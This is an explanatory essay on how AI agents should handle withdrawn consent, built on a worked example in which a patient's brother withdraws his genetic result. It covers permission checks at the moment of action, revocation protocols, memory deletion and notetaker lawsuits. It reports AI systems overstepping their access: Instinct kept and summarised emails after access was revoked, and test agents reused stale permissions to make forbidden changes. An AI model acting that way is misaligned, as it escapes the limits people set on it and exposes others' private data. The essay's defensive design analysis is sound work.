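None of this would help Tom by itself. The events that Microsoft lists include a disabled account, a changed password and an administrator's decision to revoke a user's tokens. Tom's email is none of these, so Maya's tokens would remain valid. Cancelling her email token would stop the agent from sending the file, but it would also stop it from sending her own letters, which it is still allowed to send. The software needs to check the permission for this specific message.

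### Commit-time authorisation

Santos-Grueiro proposes such a check, called commit-time authorisation. The service that makes a change lasting, known as the sink, must find a complete and current justification for the exact action at the moment it carries it out. The evidence is of five kinds:

| Evidence | What it must show | For the message to clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is in force and names this exact action | Maya and Tom both agree to clinic B receiving this file |
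| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | Clinic B is still independent of Maya's hospital |
| Dependency | Any earlier step that had to finish has finished | The agent has removed pages that Maya didn't want to share |
| Binding | The action about to happen is the approved one | The file and the address are the ones they approved |
| Eligibility | The route to the action is still open | Maya hasn't cancelled the subagent's part of the task |

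A policy always requires a grant and a binding, and it requires the other kinds where they matter.

In symbols, let σ be the current state of the records and c the exact action, including its target and a digital fingerprint of its contents. Together they form the situation x = (σ, c). A justification J consists of a grant g, premises P, dependencies O, a binding b and eligibility e. It is valid when:

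Valid(x, J) ≡ Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

The sign ∧ means "and". Shape requires every necessary piece of evidence to appear exactly once. Trusted requires each piece to come from someone entitled to supply it, such as the owner of the record. Coherent requires all the pieces to belong to the same justification. The last five conditions test the five kinds of evidence against the current records.

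An action may have several possible justifications, which form a set C. The sink may carry out the action if at least one of them is valid:

CTA(x, C) ≡ ∃J ∈ C: Valid(x, J)

So, as with the joint bank account, an action can still go ahead after one approval ends if another covers it by itself.

The coherence condition prevents the software from assembling an approval that nobody gave. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for a change to a ticket at version 7. After the ticket moves to version 8, someone gives approval 4 for the same change at that version, but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still in force.

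A program that tests each kind of evidence separately would allow the change, because it would find a live grant in approval 3 and the current version number in approval 4. Both are genuine, but the only live approval is for a version that no longer exists. Commit-time authorisation rejects approval 3 because its premise is out of date, approval 4 because its grant has ended, and the mixture because its parts come from different approvals.

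Maya's agent could make this mistake if she approved sending clinic B a file of two letters, then approved sending a longer file and withdrew the second approval. A piecemeal check could combine her still-valid approval of the short file with the current contents of the long one. When Santos-Grueiro removed the coherence test from a working system, the system accepted such a mixture. But the example was artificial, and there is no evidence of how often this happens in practice.

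The conditions can also be too strict. In one comparison, the software blocked all nine harmless cases when any change elsewhere in the service invalidated an approval, but allowed all nine when each approval depended only on facts relevant to its action. Maya's agent would have the same problem if a new calendar appointment cancelled her permission to send the letters.

### Reservations across services

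The sink can combine the check and the action in one indivisible step only if it controls the relevant records. In Maya's case, one service might store Tom's consent while another sends the email. The mail service can check Tom's consent with the first service, but he may withdraw it while the reply is in transit.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. The consent service checks that the justification is valid and then issues a pass that expires soon and covers one exact action, down to the file and recipient. The mail service uses up the pass in the same step as it sends the message, so the pass works only once.

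A reservation can remain valid after the consent behind it ends, because the mail service doesn't check consent again. In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock that expired at tick 12. The approval ended at tick 11, but the sink would still accept the reservation at tick 12. The sink refused it at tick 13. Similarly, a three-second reservation issued at 10:30:58 would still let Tom's result go out at 10:31:00, a second after he withdrew consent.

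If a reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is accurate to within ε, the sink can use the reservation no later than τ + 2ε after issue. For a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, this limit is 1.002 seconds. In tests with two cloud computers and sixteen programs working on separate records, almost 97% of attempts finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and practically all finished within 300 milliseconds. The remaining exposure can therefore be well under a second, compared with an average of half an hour for the 60-minute token.

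Closing this gap completely requires reservations that someone can cancel, or a final step that both services complete together. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) have the final service check again for revocation before it uses a permit. They point out that a digital signature identifies who issued a permit but doesn't prove that it is still current. In their company's own scripted tests, the system blocked all 2,560 attacks and completed all 700 legitimate tasks. When Santos-Grueiro tested it, it refused a permit whose approval had been withdrawn, but it acted on another permit for version 7 of a ticket that was already at version 8. Checking again for withdrawal therefore doesn't necessarily detect a change in the facts.

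### What the proofs guarantee, and what the check costs

Santos-Grueiro proved the main guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Every action the sink carries out has a complete, valid justification at that moment, whatever sequence of withdrawals and other changes occurs. Another theorem shows that a reservation works only once, only for its own action, and only within the time limit above.

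The guarantees depend on several assumptions. Every relevant action must go through the sink, which must check and act in one indivisible step. The policy must list every fact that matters. If it doesn't mention that Maya wanted an independent clinic, the sink will send her file to a clinic her hospital owns, and the theorems will still hold. Those who supply the evidence must be honest and never reuse an identifier, and the time limit requires accurate clocks. The proofs concern a mathematical model of the system and don't show that the program implements the model correctly or recovers properly from a crash.

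Checking permission before each action adds little delay, so speed is a poor reason to check only at the start of a task. The new program's initial check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program enforcing the same rules. The complete process, including the reservation, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. For an agent that acts twice a minute, this would take about a tenth of a second per minute.

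### Permissions that close with a subtask

Checking at the commit point stops an unauthorised action, but it leaves the agent with tools it no longer needs. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a system that revokes programming agents' temporary permissions when the relevant part of the task ends.

In one example, an agent has to add a time limit to a program. It starts with access to one file and its tests, and later finds that it also needs to edit a second file. It asks for access, and Portico checks the request against rules written before the task began. If the rules allow it, Portico issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and the kinds of action requested. The agent uses the handle to make its edits. When the tests pass, Portico removes the handle and rejects any attempt to reuse it.

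Portico accepts only events from trusted sources, such as a test that Portico ran itself or a cancellation by a person whose identity it has checked. The agent therefore can't keep a permission open by saying it still needs it, or close one by saying it has finished. Once a permission closes, the agent may still remember the file's name, but it can't open the file without a new handle.

In Maya's case, the clinic B subagent could have a handle for Tom's result that closes once the subagent has sent the file, or earlier if Tom withdraws his consent. If the handles for Maya's letters also closed after each clinic had its copy, the agent would have none left when the insurer wrote at 10:40. It would have to ask for a new one, and the rules could require Maya's approval.

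Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never removed them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read a file again, Portico refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases, an old handle let the agent make a forbidden change under the other version, but never under Portico. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they are weak evidence of how often agents would misuse an old permission, since the tests made them try.

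Closing permissions can also stop agents from completing tasks. In one set of programming tasks, Portico completed 161 of 185 runs, while a fixed list of allowed tools and files completed 180. However, all of Portico's runs stayed within the permitted scope, compared with 92% under the fixed list. In tests on real software projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with Portico and in all 42 when permissions stayed open. Some failures occurred because a permission closed too early or the agent didn't ask for a new one. Whoever sets up such a system needs to make permissions easy to reopen, or users will be tempted to leave everything open.

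Portico also needs a check at the commit point. When a permission closes, removing the handle blocks later requests but doesn't stop an action Portico has already approved. The tests avoided this problem by handling requests one at a time. A system with several subagents would have to check the handle again immediately before each action took effect.

### Should the model or the surrounding software decide?

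In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that instructions to a model can't enforce a limit, because a hostile document might cause the model to ignore them or the model might make a mistake. Under the proposal, software outside the model checks every action against the task and against what the agent has already accessed. The network separately restricts where data can go.

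When an agent requests sensitive data, the software can block certain destinations for the rest of the task before releasing the data. Before releasing Tom's result, for example, it could limit the agent's outgoing email to the two clinics. A message to the insurer would then fail, however convincing the insurer's request was. The rule would also stop a harmless email to Maya's pharmacy, and Silverlock accepts that broad rules will block some legitimate work.

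The software can enforce only the limits someone has turned into rules. A program that compares addresses and dates won't recognise an indirect withdrawal, such as Maya's "hold on", or an insurer's request worded to sound like a second opinion, though a model may recognise both.

The model can't respond to a withdrawal it never receives notice of. In the experiments described earlier, even the strongest models usually continued without such notice.

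A sensible arrangement has the model interpret messages and mark a permission as unknown whenever the permission is in doubt, which pauses the work. The model shouldn't be able to restore a permission on its own, because a misreading could then expose Tom's data. At the commit point, the software checks the record and decides whether the action can go ahead.

The company also has to put this check somewhere it controls. Clinic B's server isn't expected to check whether Tom still agrees before it accepts an email, so the company's outgoing mail server is the last place to stop the email. If the subagent can also upload files through a web browser, the check has to cover uploads too.

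The commit point for personal data can come before the agent submits a form. If clinic B's website uploads a file as soon as the subagent selects it, stopping before the "submit" button is too late. The same applies if the agent sends Tom's result to an outside translation service while preparing the file. Santos-Grueiro's guarantees don't cover information that has already been disclosed. Clinic A has had Tom's result since 10:20, so a check at 10:31 can't take it back.

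## What should happen to unfinished work and data after consent is withdrawn?

When Tom withdraws his consent at 10:30, a subagent is about to email his genetic test result to clinic B, the agent's notes mention the result, and clinic A has had a copy for ten minutes. Stopping that email deals with only one of these problems, and the order in which the agent handles them matters.

| Step | In Maya's case | Why it comes at this point |
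|---|---|---|
| 1. Block new uses | Mark Tom's permission as withdrawn, so that the mail server refuses any file with his result | The other steps take time, and the agent could send another copy meanwhile |
| 2. Reach delegated and queued work | Stop the clinic B subagent and take its email out of the queue | This work can continue without the main agent |
| 3. Find a safe stopping point | Restore any file that the agent had only half replaced | Undoing a step while it is still running can leave a worse mess |
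| 4. Undo what can be undone | Switch off links to the file and ask clinic A to delete its copy | The sooner clinic A hears, the less likely it is that a doctor has read the result |
| 5. Deal with copies and conclusions | Delete the result and redo the notes based on it | Deleting earlier could destroy the records that show where the result went |
| 6. Report what happened | Tell Tom where his result went, and tell Maya what has changed | The agent now knows most of the answer |

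The agent should confirm Tom's withdrawal as soon as the block is in place, so he doesn't have to wait until step 6 to hear anything. If one service is slow to respond at step 2, the agent should go on to the later steps without waiting for it.

### Stopping work that the agent has handed on

Cancelling a task doesn't always stop it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that a paused, cancelled or timed-out run would have no further effects.

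*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which work can continue after a task is cancelled. A remote program works under two separate permissions, A and B. A task under permission A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the local program exit. The work appears to be over, but the queue has already accepted the message, so the remote program can still act on the reservation. Shutting down the remote program would also be wrong, because it may still be working under permission B.

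Zhu and Wang therefore define quiescence, the state in which all work under one permission has come to rest. It requires that no service may accept another protected action under the withdrawn permission, and that the system has a record of what happened to all work that depended on it. Each piece of work must have ended, have a receipt showing that a service had already admitted it, or have moved to another permission that is sufficient by itself. Unrelated work can continue.

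Their protocol begins with a "cut", an entry in a central ledger that retires the permission, so nobody can delegate it further or get new credentials under it. Each service then puts up a "fence" and refuses any later action that relies on the retired permission. The fences can't all go up at the moment of the cut, so an action already in motion may get through before a service's fence is up. The service has to issue a receipt for each such action, and for any action it had admitted before the cut but not finished.

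With invented times, Tom's withdrawal might go like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:30:02 | The ledger retires Tom's permission. |
| 10:30:03 | The mail server admits an email that contains his result. |
| 10:30:04 | The mail server's fence goes up. |
| 10:30:05 | A second email with his result arrives, and the server refuses it. |
| 10:30:06 | The server issues a receipt for the first email. |

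The protocol could now correctly certify that all work under Tom's permission has stopped, even though one email went out after he withdrew. The receipt for that email is the most important part of the record for Tom, and the agent should tell him about it.

Messages in transit need separate treatment because work can remain even after both services correctly report empty queues. The sending service can report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and the receiving service can report an empty incoming queue just before it accepts that message. The protocol gives each handoff a unique number and requires exactly one outcome for it: acceptance, refusal or expiry.

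The protocol has three possible verdicts: the work is at rest, it is not at rest, or there is insufficient evidence. A timeout never counts as success. If Maya's agent had given the file to a translation service with no way to check or stop a job, the verdict would be "insufficient evidence", and the agent shouldn't tell Tom that everything has stopped.

A job may move to another permission only if that permission covers exactly the same action, so Maya's consent alone doesn't let the subagent send the file for clinic B. The subagent has to prepare a new file with only Maya's letters and treat sending it as a new action. In one of the tests, the ledger rejected an action that required two permissions when the program presented only one.

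Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, using a ledger and programs on their own system, with harmless records in place of real emails or bookings. A late action got through in both cases with only a cancellation and in the one case with a cut but no fence. With a cut and a fence, the ledger blocked the late action both times. It also blocked a late action after a restart, and an action by a second program that was using out-of-date information. All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker produced the same results, and it rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

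These results are good evidence that the fence is essential, but the tests involved no outside providers. Real services would have to supply fences and receipts. Cancellation is treated as a request in MCP and A2A, two common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other. Even a perfect certificate wouldn't reverse an action or make someone forget what they have already read.

### When stopping halfway does more harm than finishing

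Suppose the agent is replacing a document in Maya's patient account, and she writes "stop" after it has deleted the old version but before it has uploaded the new one. If the agent stops immediately, her doctors will find neither version of the document in her account.

This is a good reason not to freeze every process the moment a withdrawal arrives, but a weaker reason to finish the task, because the agent can usually reach a safe state by undoing the current step. Here it can restore the old version, which leaves Maya where she was before the step began.

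An agent may complete a step without asking if stopping would leave someone worse off than before the step, there is no time to ask, and completing it doesn't use or disclose data for which the person has withdrawn consent. If undoing the step is as safe as completing it, the agent should undo it. If completing the step would disclose the withdrawn data, the agent should stop and involve a human. In some emergencies, someone's health may depend on the disclosure, but an agent that arranges appointments is poorly equipped to recognise them.

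Most losses from stopping are smaller, and the agent should let the person decide whether to accept them. Suppose Maya has allowed her agent to pay clinic B €200. The agent has paid a €50 deposit, which she will lose unless the other €150 arrives by 10:45. At 10:35 she tells it to make no more payments. Paying the €150 would save the deposit but violate her instruction. The agent should stop and tell her about the deadline immediately, since she may have forgotten the deposit. If she doesn't answer by 10:45, it should still not pay, even though she will lose the deposit.

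That may turn out to be a mistake, and she may be annoyed about the €50. But abandoning a half-finished task nearly always looks wasteful. If agents could finish whenever they judged it less wasteful than stopping, people could rarely stop a task partway through.

When one person withdraws consent, someone else sometimes bears the consequences. If clinic B won't see Maya without a relative's test result, she loses the appointment when Tom withdraws permission to use his. The agent can ask her whether to continue without the result or look for another clinic, but only Tom can allow it to use the result.

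Undoing a step can also require someone's permission. If the agent has booked an appointment for Maya at clinic A, it shouldn't cancel the booking just because Tom has withdrawn consent, since the appointment is hers and she still wants it. The agent should undo only the uses of Tom's data, for instance by removing his result from a shared folder.

### Cutting off access leaves the copies

In August 2026, early testers of Instinct, an invitation-only personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, complained that it had kept and summarised their emails after they revoked its access (SC Media, *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, summarising a TechCrunch story). The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) identifies one of them as Claire Vo, who received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting the assistant from her Google account.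 When she asked why, the bot replied that it had stored the emails in plain text for later searches. Another tester, Peter Yang, said that it wouldn't delete his Gmail records until the team added a tool to do so. The company later told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the concerns seriously.

As The AI Downside points out, Vo's summary doesn't prove that Instinct was still fetching new mail, because the summary could have come from copies Instinct already had. The bot's own explanation is consistent with that, though it is weak evidence.

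Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on 26 August, separates ending access from deleting data. Users can revoke Google access in the settings or by telling the agent. To delete what Instinct has already collected from Google, they can request deletion or delete their account. Users can also opt out of having data from other sources train the company's models, but this applies only to future training, and the company may keep using models it has already trained on that data.

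Someone who disconnects an inbox probably expects the assistant to stop using its contents. A safer design would block access to the stored copies as soon as the user revokes access to the inbox, then ask whether to delete them. With that design, someone who is only changing their password could keep the copies, and Vo would not have received a summary.

### Memories built on withdrawn data

A conclusion drawn from Tom's result may not mention him, so it can be harder to recognise than a stored email. Ding and colleagues found that most methods for making agents forget only make old memories less likely to come up in a search. Even when a user deletes a memory by hand, summaries based on it usually survive. The model's replies are another source of copies. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that information from a deleted prompt can persist in later answers in the same chat.

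In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets in long test conversations, had a model, Qwen2.5-7B, write an agent's memories from the conversations, and then deleted the messages that contained the secrets. An attacker with all the stored files and the current encryption keys could still recover 70 of the 71. Giving each memory its own key and destroying the key to the original message still left 67 secrets readable elsewhere. They also found that mem0, a popular memory program, copied a memory's text into its history table when deleting the memory.

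Their own system, Linera, encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys to everything the model could see when it wrote that memory. If Maya's agent used Linera and destroyed the key to Tom's result, every summary written with the result in view would become unreadable, including copies in backups, and the software wouldn't have to find them first. In the same test, the attacker recovered none of the secrets from Linera.

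Linera also destroys many memories that contain nothing secret. A memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f, where p is the probability that each message is forgotten. Deleting 1% of messages should therefore erase about 4% of memories based on four messages and about 63% of those based on a hundred. In the tests, it erased 3.8% of memories written from four-message extracts and 73.0% of those written from whole sessions. The extracts also produced better answers. Recreating the lost memories from the remaining material restored answer quality, but required another call to the model for each affected session or extract.

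This is a reason for Maya's agent to have one subagent read Tom's result separately and write a single note about it. If the main agent reads the result along with everything else, almost all its later notes could depend on that result.

### Finding the affected memories without discarding sound ones

Much of what an agent wrote after seeing a fact may not need to change. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts, six of them wrong at first. It stored yes-or-no conclusions based on those facts, then further conclusions based on the first conclusions. When the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly. Removing the outdated conclusion raised this to 99.6%.

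Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair. Suppose an assistant concludes that an order can go out because two suppliers each have the stock to fill it. If it later learns that one supplier has none, the conclusion still holds. The researchers asked a model to record only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. Following these records reached about half of the dependent conclusions in the longest chains, but 95% to 100% of the outdated ones in all the tests. Following random records of the same size reached about two-thirds of the outdated ones. In a separate test where every link in a chain was essential, the selective records left out almost nothing.

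Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose marking affected memories instead of deleting them. When new information arrives, their system gives each memory one of four states: active, needing verification, useful only as history, or superseded. If a hotel sells out, the note that it has rooms becomes superseded, and the claim based on that note needs verification. The decision to book there becomes useful only as history. A note about a similar hotel stays active, because nothing connects it to the change.

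The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each, about the present situation, an outdated assumption and the past. It gave more correct answers than the other methods tested. Without the step that passes a change along to dependent memories, its errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300 answers, but this difference could be due to chance. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers supplied the links between memories and every case had the same short chain. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, also calls it an open question how reliably memory systems can trace such links.

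Both studies deal with facts that have changed. Tom's result is as accurate as it was at 10:05, but the agent may no longer use it. A record of what each note depends on could therefore miss a disclosure that matters to him. For example, a note about clinic opening hours might mention his result. The opening hours don't depend on the result, but the note still discloses it. PACMI's practice of keeping old text for historical questions would also be wrong for the result, although it suits the record that he once consented.

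After consent to use a result is withdrawn, the agent should start with everything it wrote while that result was in its context. It can block all of that at once, then rebuild what it still needs from material it is still allowed to use. Selective records can help it decide what to rebuild first.

| What the agent made | How Tom's result affected it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the family history | It states the result | Delete it and write a new one from Maya's letters |
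| Shortlist of clinics | The result moved specialists in inherited disease to the top | Delete it and rank the clinics again without the result |
| Draft letter to clinic B | One paragraph discusses the result | Delete the draft and write a new one, since other paragraphs may hint at it |
| Covering letter already sent to clinic A | It mentions the result | Delete the agent's copy, but keep a record of the time and recipient |
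| Appointment at clinic A | None | Keep it |

The new shortlist may be identical to the old one if Maya's letters already point to an inherited disease. The agent can still use the new shortlist, because its ranking no longer depends on Tom's data.

### The copy at clinic A

How much the agent can take back from clinic A depends on how it sent the file. If it sent a link to a file on the company's own server, it can disable the link and check whether anyone has downloaded the file. If it attached the file to the email, it can't remove the file from the clinic's inbox. Encryption such as Linera's doesn't help with a readable copy that has already left the system.

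The agent can only ask the clinic to do the rest. It should identify the file by its arrival time and the page number, without repeating the result. It should ask the clinic to stop using the result for Maya's second opinion, not to pass it on, and to delete it unless the law lets the clinic keep it. It should also ask whether anyone has read or forwarded the result. Attaching a replacement file with only Maya's letters would let the clinic continue with her case.

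A doctor who has read Tom's result can't forget it, and the second opinion may rely on it. The agent should ask the clinic to say if the opinion does. If the opinion includes a paragraph about Tom, the agent can pass the whole opinion to Maya because it is advice about her health. It shouldn't store that paragraph in its notes or send it to clinic B, because that would put Tom's result back in use.

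Maya needs to know that Tom has withdrawn, because otherwise she might tell the agent to send his result again. The agent should also tell her that clinic B will get a shorter file and that clinic A's opinion may have to change. She doesn't need to see Tom's message or his reasons, unless he wants her to.

The agent should tell Tom which document clinic A received and when, what it has asked the clinic to do, and whether any email got through after 10:30. It should also tell him which of its own copies it has deleted and which it hasn't, such as those in backups. At 10:35 it might write: "Clinic A has had your result since 10:20. I have asked it to delete the result and will write again when it replies. Clinic B has not received it." If clinic A hasn't answered by the next day, the agent should ask again and tell Tom it is still waiting.

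## Whose consent counts when other people are affected?

Tom could stop the agent from using his result even though it works for Maya. He spoke for himself, and the agent had the message he wrote. Often someone else decides for the person affected, or relays what that person supposedly agreed to. Sometimes the refusal comes from the owner of a website the agent has to use. The agent needs different evidence in each of these cases.

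| Case | Example | Evidence the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| A third party consents for themselves | Tom agrees to the use of his result | A current message from Tom that covers this use |
| Someone consents for another person | Maya agrees to treatment for her father, who has dementia | Proof that she may make this decision for him, and no sign that he has refused |
| Someone reports another person's consent | Maya types "Tom's fine with it" | Tom's own message, or his answer when the agent asks him |
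| A service owner refuses what the user allows | Clinic B's website bars AI agents | The owner's terms or notice, and the owner's permission if the agent is to continue |

### A latecomer objects to the transcript

Suppose Maya and a doctor agree to let an agent transcribe their 15:00 video call. At 15:12 Maya's mother joins to talk about illness in the family, and a minute later she notices the transcript and objects.

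Whether the agent has already broken the law depends partly on where the callers are. The US federal Wiretap Act generally allows a recording if one party consents, so Maya's agreement would be enough. California requires the consent of all parties to a confidential conversation, as Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*. An agent seldom knows where every caller is, so it should follow the stricter rule.

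Under that rule, the agent made its mistake before the mother objected, when it transcribed her first minute without asking. It should have paused as soon as the list of participants changed. After she objects, it can keep the first twelve minutes, which everyone then present had agreed to. It should delete the minute from 15:12, including any copy held by the software supplier, and not resume transcribing until she leaves or changes her mind.

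Leaving only her voice out of the transcript wouldn't solve the problem, because the software would have to process her speech to remove it, and the doctor might repeat what she said. Maya could take notes by hand instead.

The agent may need to show later that it stopped, but Jenkins and colleagues warn that records kept for accountability can themselves become surveillance. A line noting that a participant objected at 15:13 is enough, and it needn't include her voice or her reasons.

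### What the notetaker lawsuits are about

A notice that a call is being recorded may not be enough either. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant alleges that SoundHound's voice agent answered, transcribed the call, collected her card details and kept the data to improve the company's models. She had heard that the call would be recorded, but argues that she didn't learn from this that an outside AI company would use the conversation for its own purposes. So before Maya's mother decides, she should learn who will receive the transcript and whether anyone will train a model on it.

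*Chamberlain v. Granola* concerns a notetaker that other people in a meeting can't see. It allegedly captures audio directly from the customer's microphone and speakers, so no bot appears among the participants. Granola offers chat messages and watermarks to announce the notetaker, but according to the complaint the customer has to switch them on. The complaint also alleges that on some plans Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Participants without an account can't opt out for themselves.

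The federal exception for one party's consent doesn't apply if someone intercepts a conversation in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. The plaintiff in the Granola suit argues that the company's alleged violations of California law meet that condition. If the courts agree, a customer's consent might not protect Granola even under the more lenient federal rule.

These are allegations. Bleicher and Landis report only one ruling in the three suits they review, and it wasn't decided on consent. In *Thele v. Google*, users objected that Google had switched on AI features in Gmail and other products by default. A federal court dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the users hadn't identified any personal information that the AI had accessed, or explained how it had harmed them. The users have since amended the complaint. The court also found that they couldn't seek an injunction,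 since they could turn the features off. That reasoning would be hard to apply to someone who had only written to a Gmail user and had no setting to change.

Another suit accuses the notetaker company Otter.ai of training its transcription tool on users' conversations, according to Ruehr in *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*. Corporate lawyers have already begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start, PYMNTS reports in *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026).

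### Judging a flow of information by its setting

Suppose that after the transcript stops, Maya's mother mentions an illness she has kept from the rest of the family, and Maya dictates this to her agent that evening. No recording law applies, because nobody recorded the remark, but her mother might still feel betrayed if the agent mentioned the illness in an email to Maya's cousins.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity helps explain why. It defines privacy as information flowing in line with the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than as secrecy or control over a file. Five things describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Consent is one such principle, as are confidentiality and legal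 compulsion.

| | Mother to doctor | Agent to cousins |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | The mother | The mother |
| Sender | The mother | Maya's agent |
| Recipient | A doctor advising her daughter | Relatives |
| Kind of information | An illness | An illness |
| Terms | In confidence, to help with Maya's diagnosis | None that the mother agreed to |

The information is the same in both columns, so an agent that only labels data as "health information" would treat both flows alike. To tell them apart, it also has to store who shared the information, with whom and why. The same is true of Tom's result. He shared it with his sister to help her doctors, so a message to clinic A kept to his terms while he agreed, but a message to her insurer would have broken them even then.

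Norms can be hard to identify, especially for new technology. Some teams treat an AI notetaker as normal office equipment, while some lawyers remove it from their meetings. Norms can also be bad, such as a family's habit of hiding diagnoses from the patient. Nissenbaum presumes against a flow of information that breaks established norms, then asks whether it serves the purposes of the setting better than those norms do. This requires moral judgment, and reasonable people will disagree about the results. The presumption is the useful part for an agent. If a flow would depart from the terms on which someone shared information, the agent can hold the information back and ask that person.

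### Deciding for someone who can't

Maya's father has dementia, and she asks the agent to arrange a scan for him. Doctors often accept a decision from a surrogate, a person who decides for a patient who can't. The patient or a court may have appointed the surrogate, or the law may give the role to a close relative. Being his daughter doesn't give Maya this role everywhere. In England, for example, relatives have no general power to consent for an adult.

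The agent therefore needs to know whether the document covers this decision, since a power over money doesn't include medical treatment. It also needs to know whether he is currently unable to make the decision himself, because a person with dementia may be able to choose between two appointments even if he can't weigh up an operation. The agent should ask for a clinician's judgment on this instead of inferring it from the diagnosis.

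In American practice, a surrogate is usually expected to start with what the patient said he wanted. If he left no instructions, the surrogate tries to make the choice he would have made, which is known as substituted judgment. If nobody can tell what he would have chosen, the surrogate chooses what is best for him.

Substituted judgment is difficult even for people who know the patient well. In a 2006 review of 16 studies, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. Most of the studies used hypothetical situations, so surrogates may be more or less accurate in real decisions. But if close relatives are wrong about a third of the time, an agent should be wary of predicting what an absent person would accept. If the father's old emails show that he hated scanners, the agent should let Maya read the emails before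 it books anything.

None of this helps Maya with Tom, because he can make his own decisions and has done so, leaving her nothing to decide for him.

### When two people share a say and one refuses

In other cases, two people have a say over the same thing and disagree, as can happen when police want to search a shared home. In *Georgia v. Randolph*, police asked Scott Randolph at his house for permission to search it, and he refused. They then asked his wife, Janet, who agreed and led an officer to a straw with what looked like cocaine on it. In 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled five to three that the search was unreasonable as to Scott, because one occupant's consent doesn't permit police to search without a warrant when another occupant is present and refuses.

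The majority relied on ordinary social expectations. A visitor who heard one resident say "come in" and the other say "stay out" wouldn't normally feel free to enter. This is close to Nissenbaum's reasoning because it is based on the customs of the place rather than on who owns it.

The rule protects only someone who is there to object. The court kept its earlier decisions allowing searches where the other occupant was asleep inside or sitting in a police car nearby. In *Fernandez v. California* (2014), a man objected to a search, police lawfully arrested him and took him away, and the woman he lived with then consented. The court allowed the search. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting in *Randolph*, complained that the rule made protection a matter of luck, because someone at the front door could refuse but someone watching television in the next room could not.

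His objection is a good reason for agents not to copy the distinction. Police at a door may have little time, but an agent can usually message an absent person and wait for a reply. If Maya and Tom keep their late grandmother's medical papers in a shared folder and Tom has written that no one should send them to a clinic, it shouldn't matter that he is offline when Maya tells an agent to send them.

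One person's refusal doesn't always override the other's consent. Maya and Tom could agree in advance that either may share anything in the folder, just as joint bank account holders can agree that either may withdraw money. Without such an agreement, a refusal should prevail for disclosures because they are hard to take back. A smaller step, such as renaming a file, needs consent from only one of them.

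### Tom's result is also partly about Maya

Genetic data is harder to divide than a folder. If one parent carries a single copy of a gene variant and Tom inherited it, his sister Maya had a one-in-two chance of inheriting it too. A test that Tom paid for, on his own blood, therefore changes the estimate of her risk. It also gives information about their parents and any children Tom has.

Courts have recognised that relatives have an interest in such data. In 2003, Iceland's Supreme Court let a young woman object to the transfer of her dead father's health records to a national database, because people could infer her own hereditary traits from them. In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), a man with Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, had refused to let doctors tell his pregnant daughter about it. The English High Court held that his doctors owed her a duty to weigh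 her interest in knowing against his confidentiality, but she lost because it found that they hadn't breached that duty.

It makes more sense to ask who may take which action than who owns the genetic information. Tom decides whether the agent may send his laboratory report. Maya can have her own blood tested without asking him, and the clinic might learn most of what it needs from that test. If the information had a single owner, the owner would have unreasonable power. Tom could veto Maya's own test because it might reveal something about him, or Maya could demand his report because it concerns her.

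Suppose a doctor had written "brother carries the variant" in one of Maya's hospital letters months ago, after she mentioned it in a consultation. This line is harder to classify because it is part of her medical history but also discloses Tom's result. After Tom withdraws his consent, the agent should leave the line out, tell the clinic that the family history is incomplete, and ask Tom whether it may restore the line. Maya can still discuss her family with the doctor herself, though whether she should is for her and Tom to decide.

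### "Tom's fine with it"

The clinic B subagent knows of Tom's agreement only from the main agent's brief, and being told that he consented is different from having his consent.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that if another AI agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved. Passing an approval down a chain can't increase anyone's authority. Claude should also check consequential approvals against other available information, particularly if the action would be harmful or irreversible.

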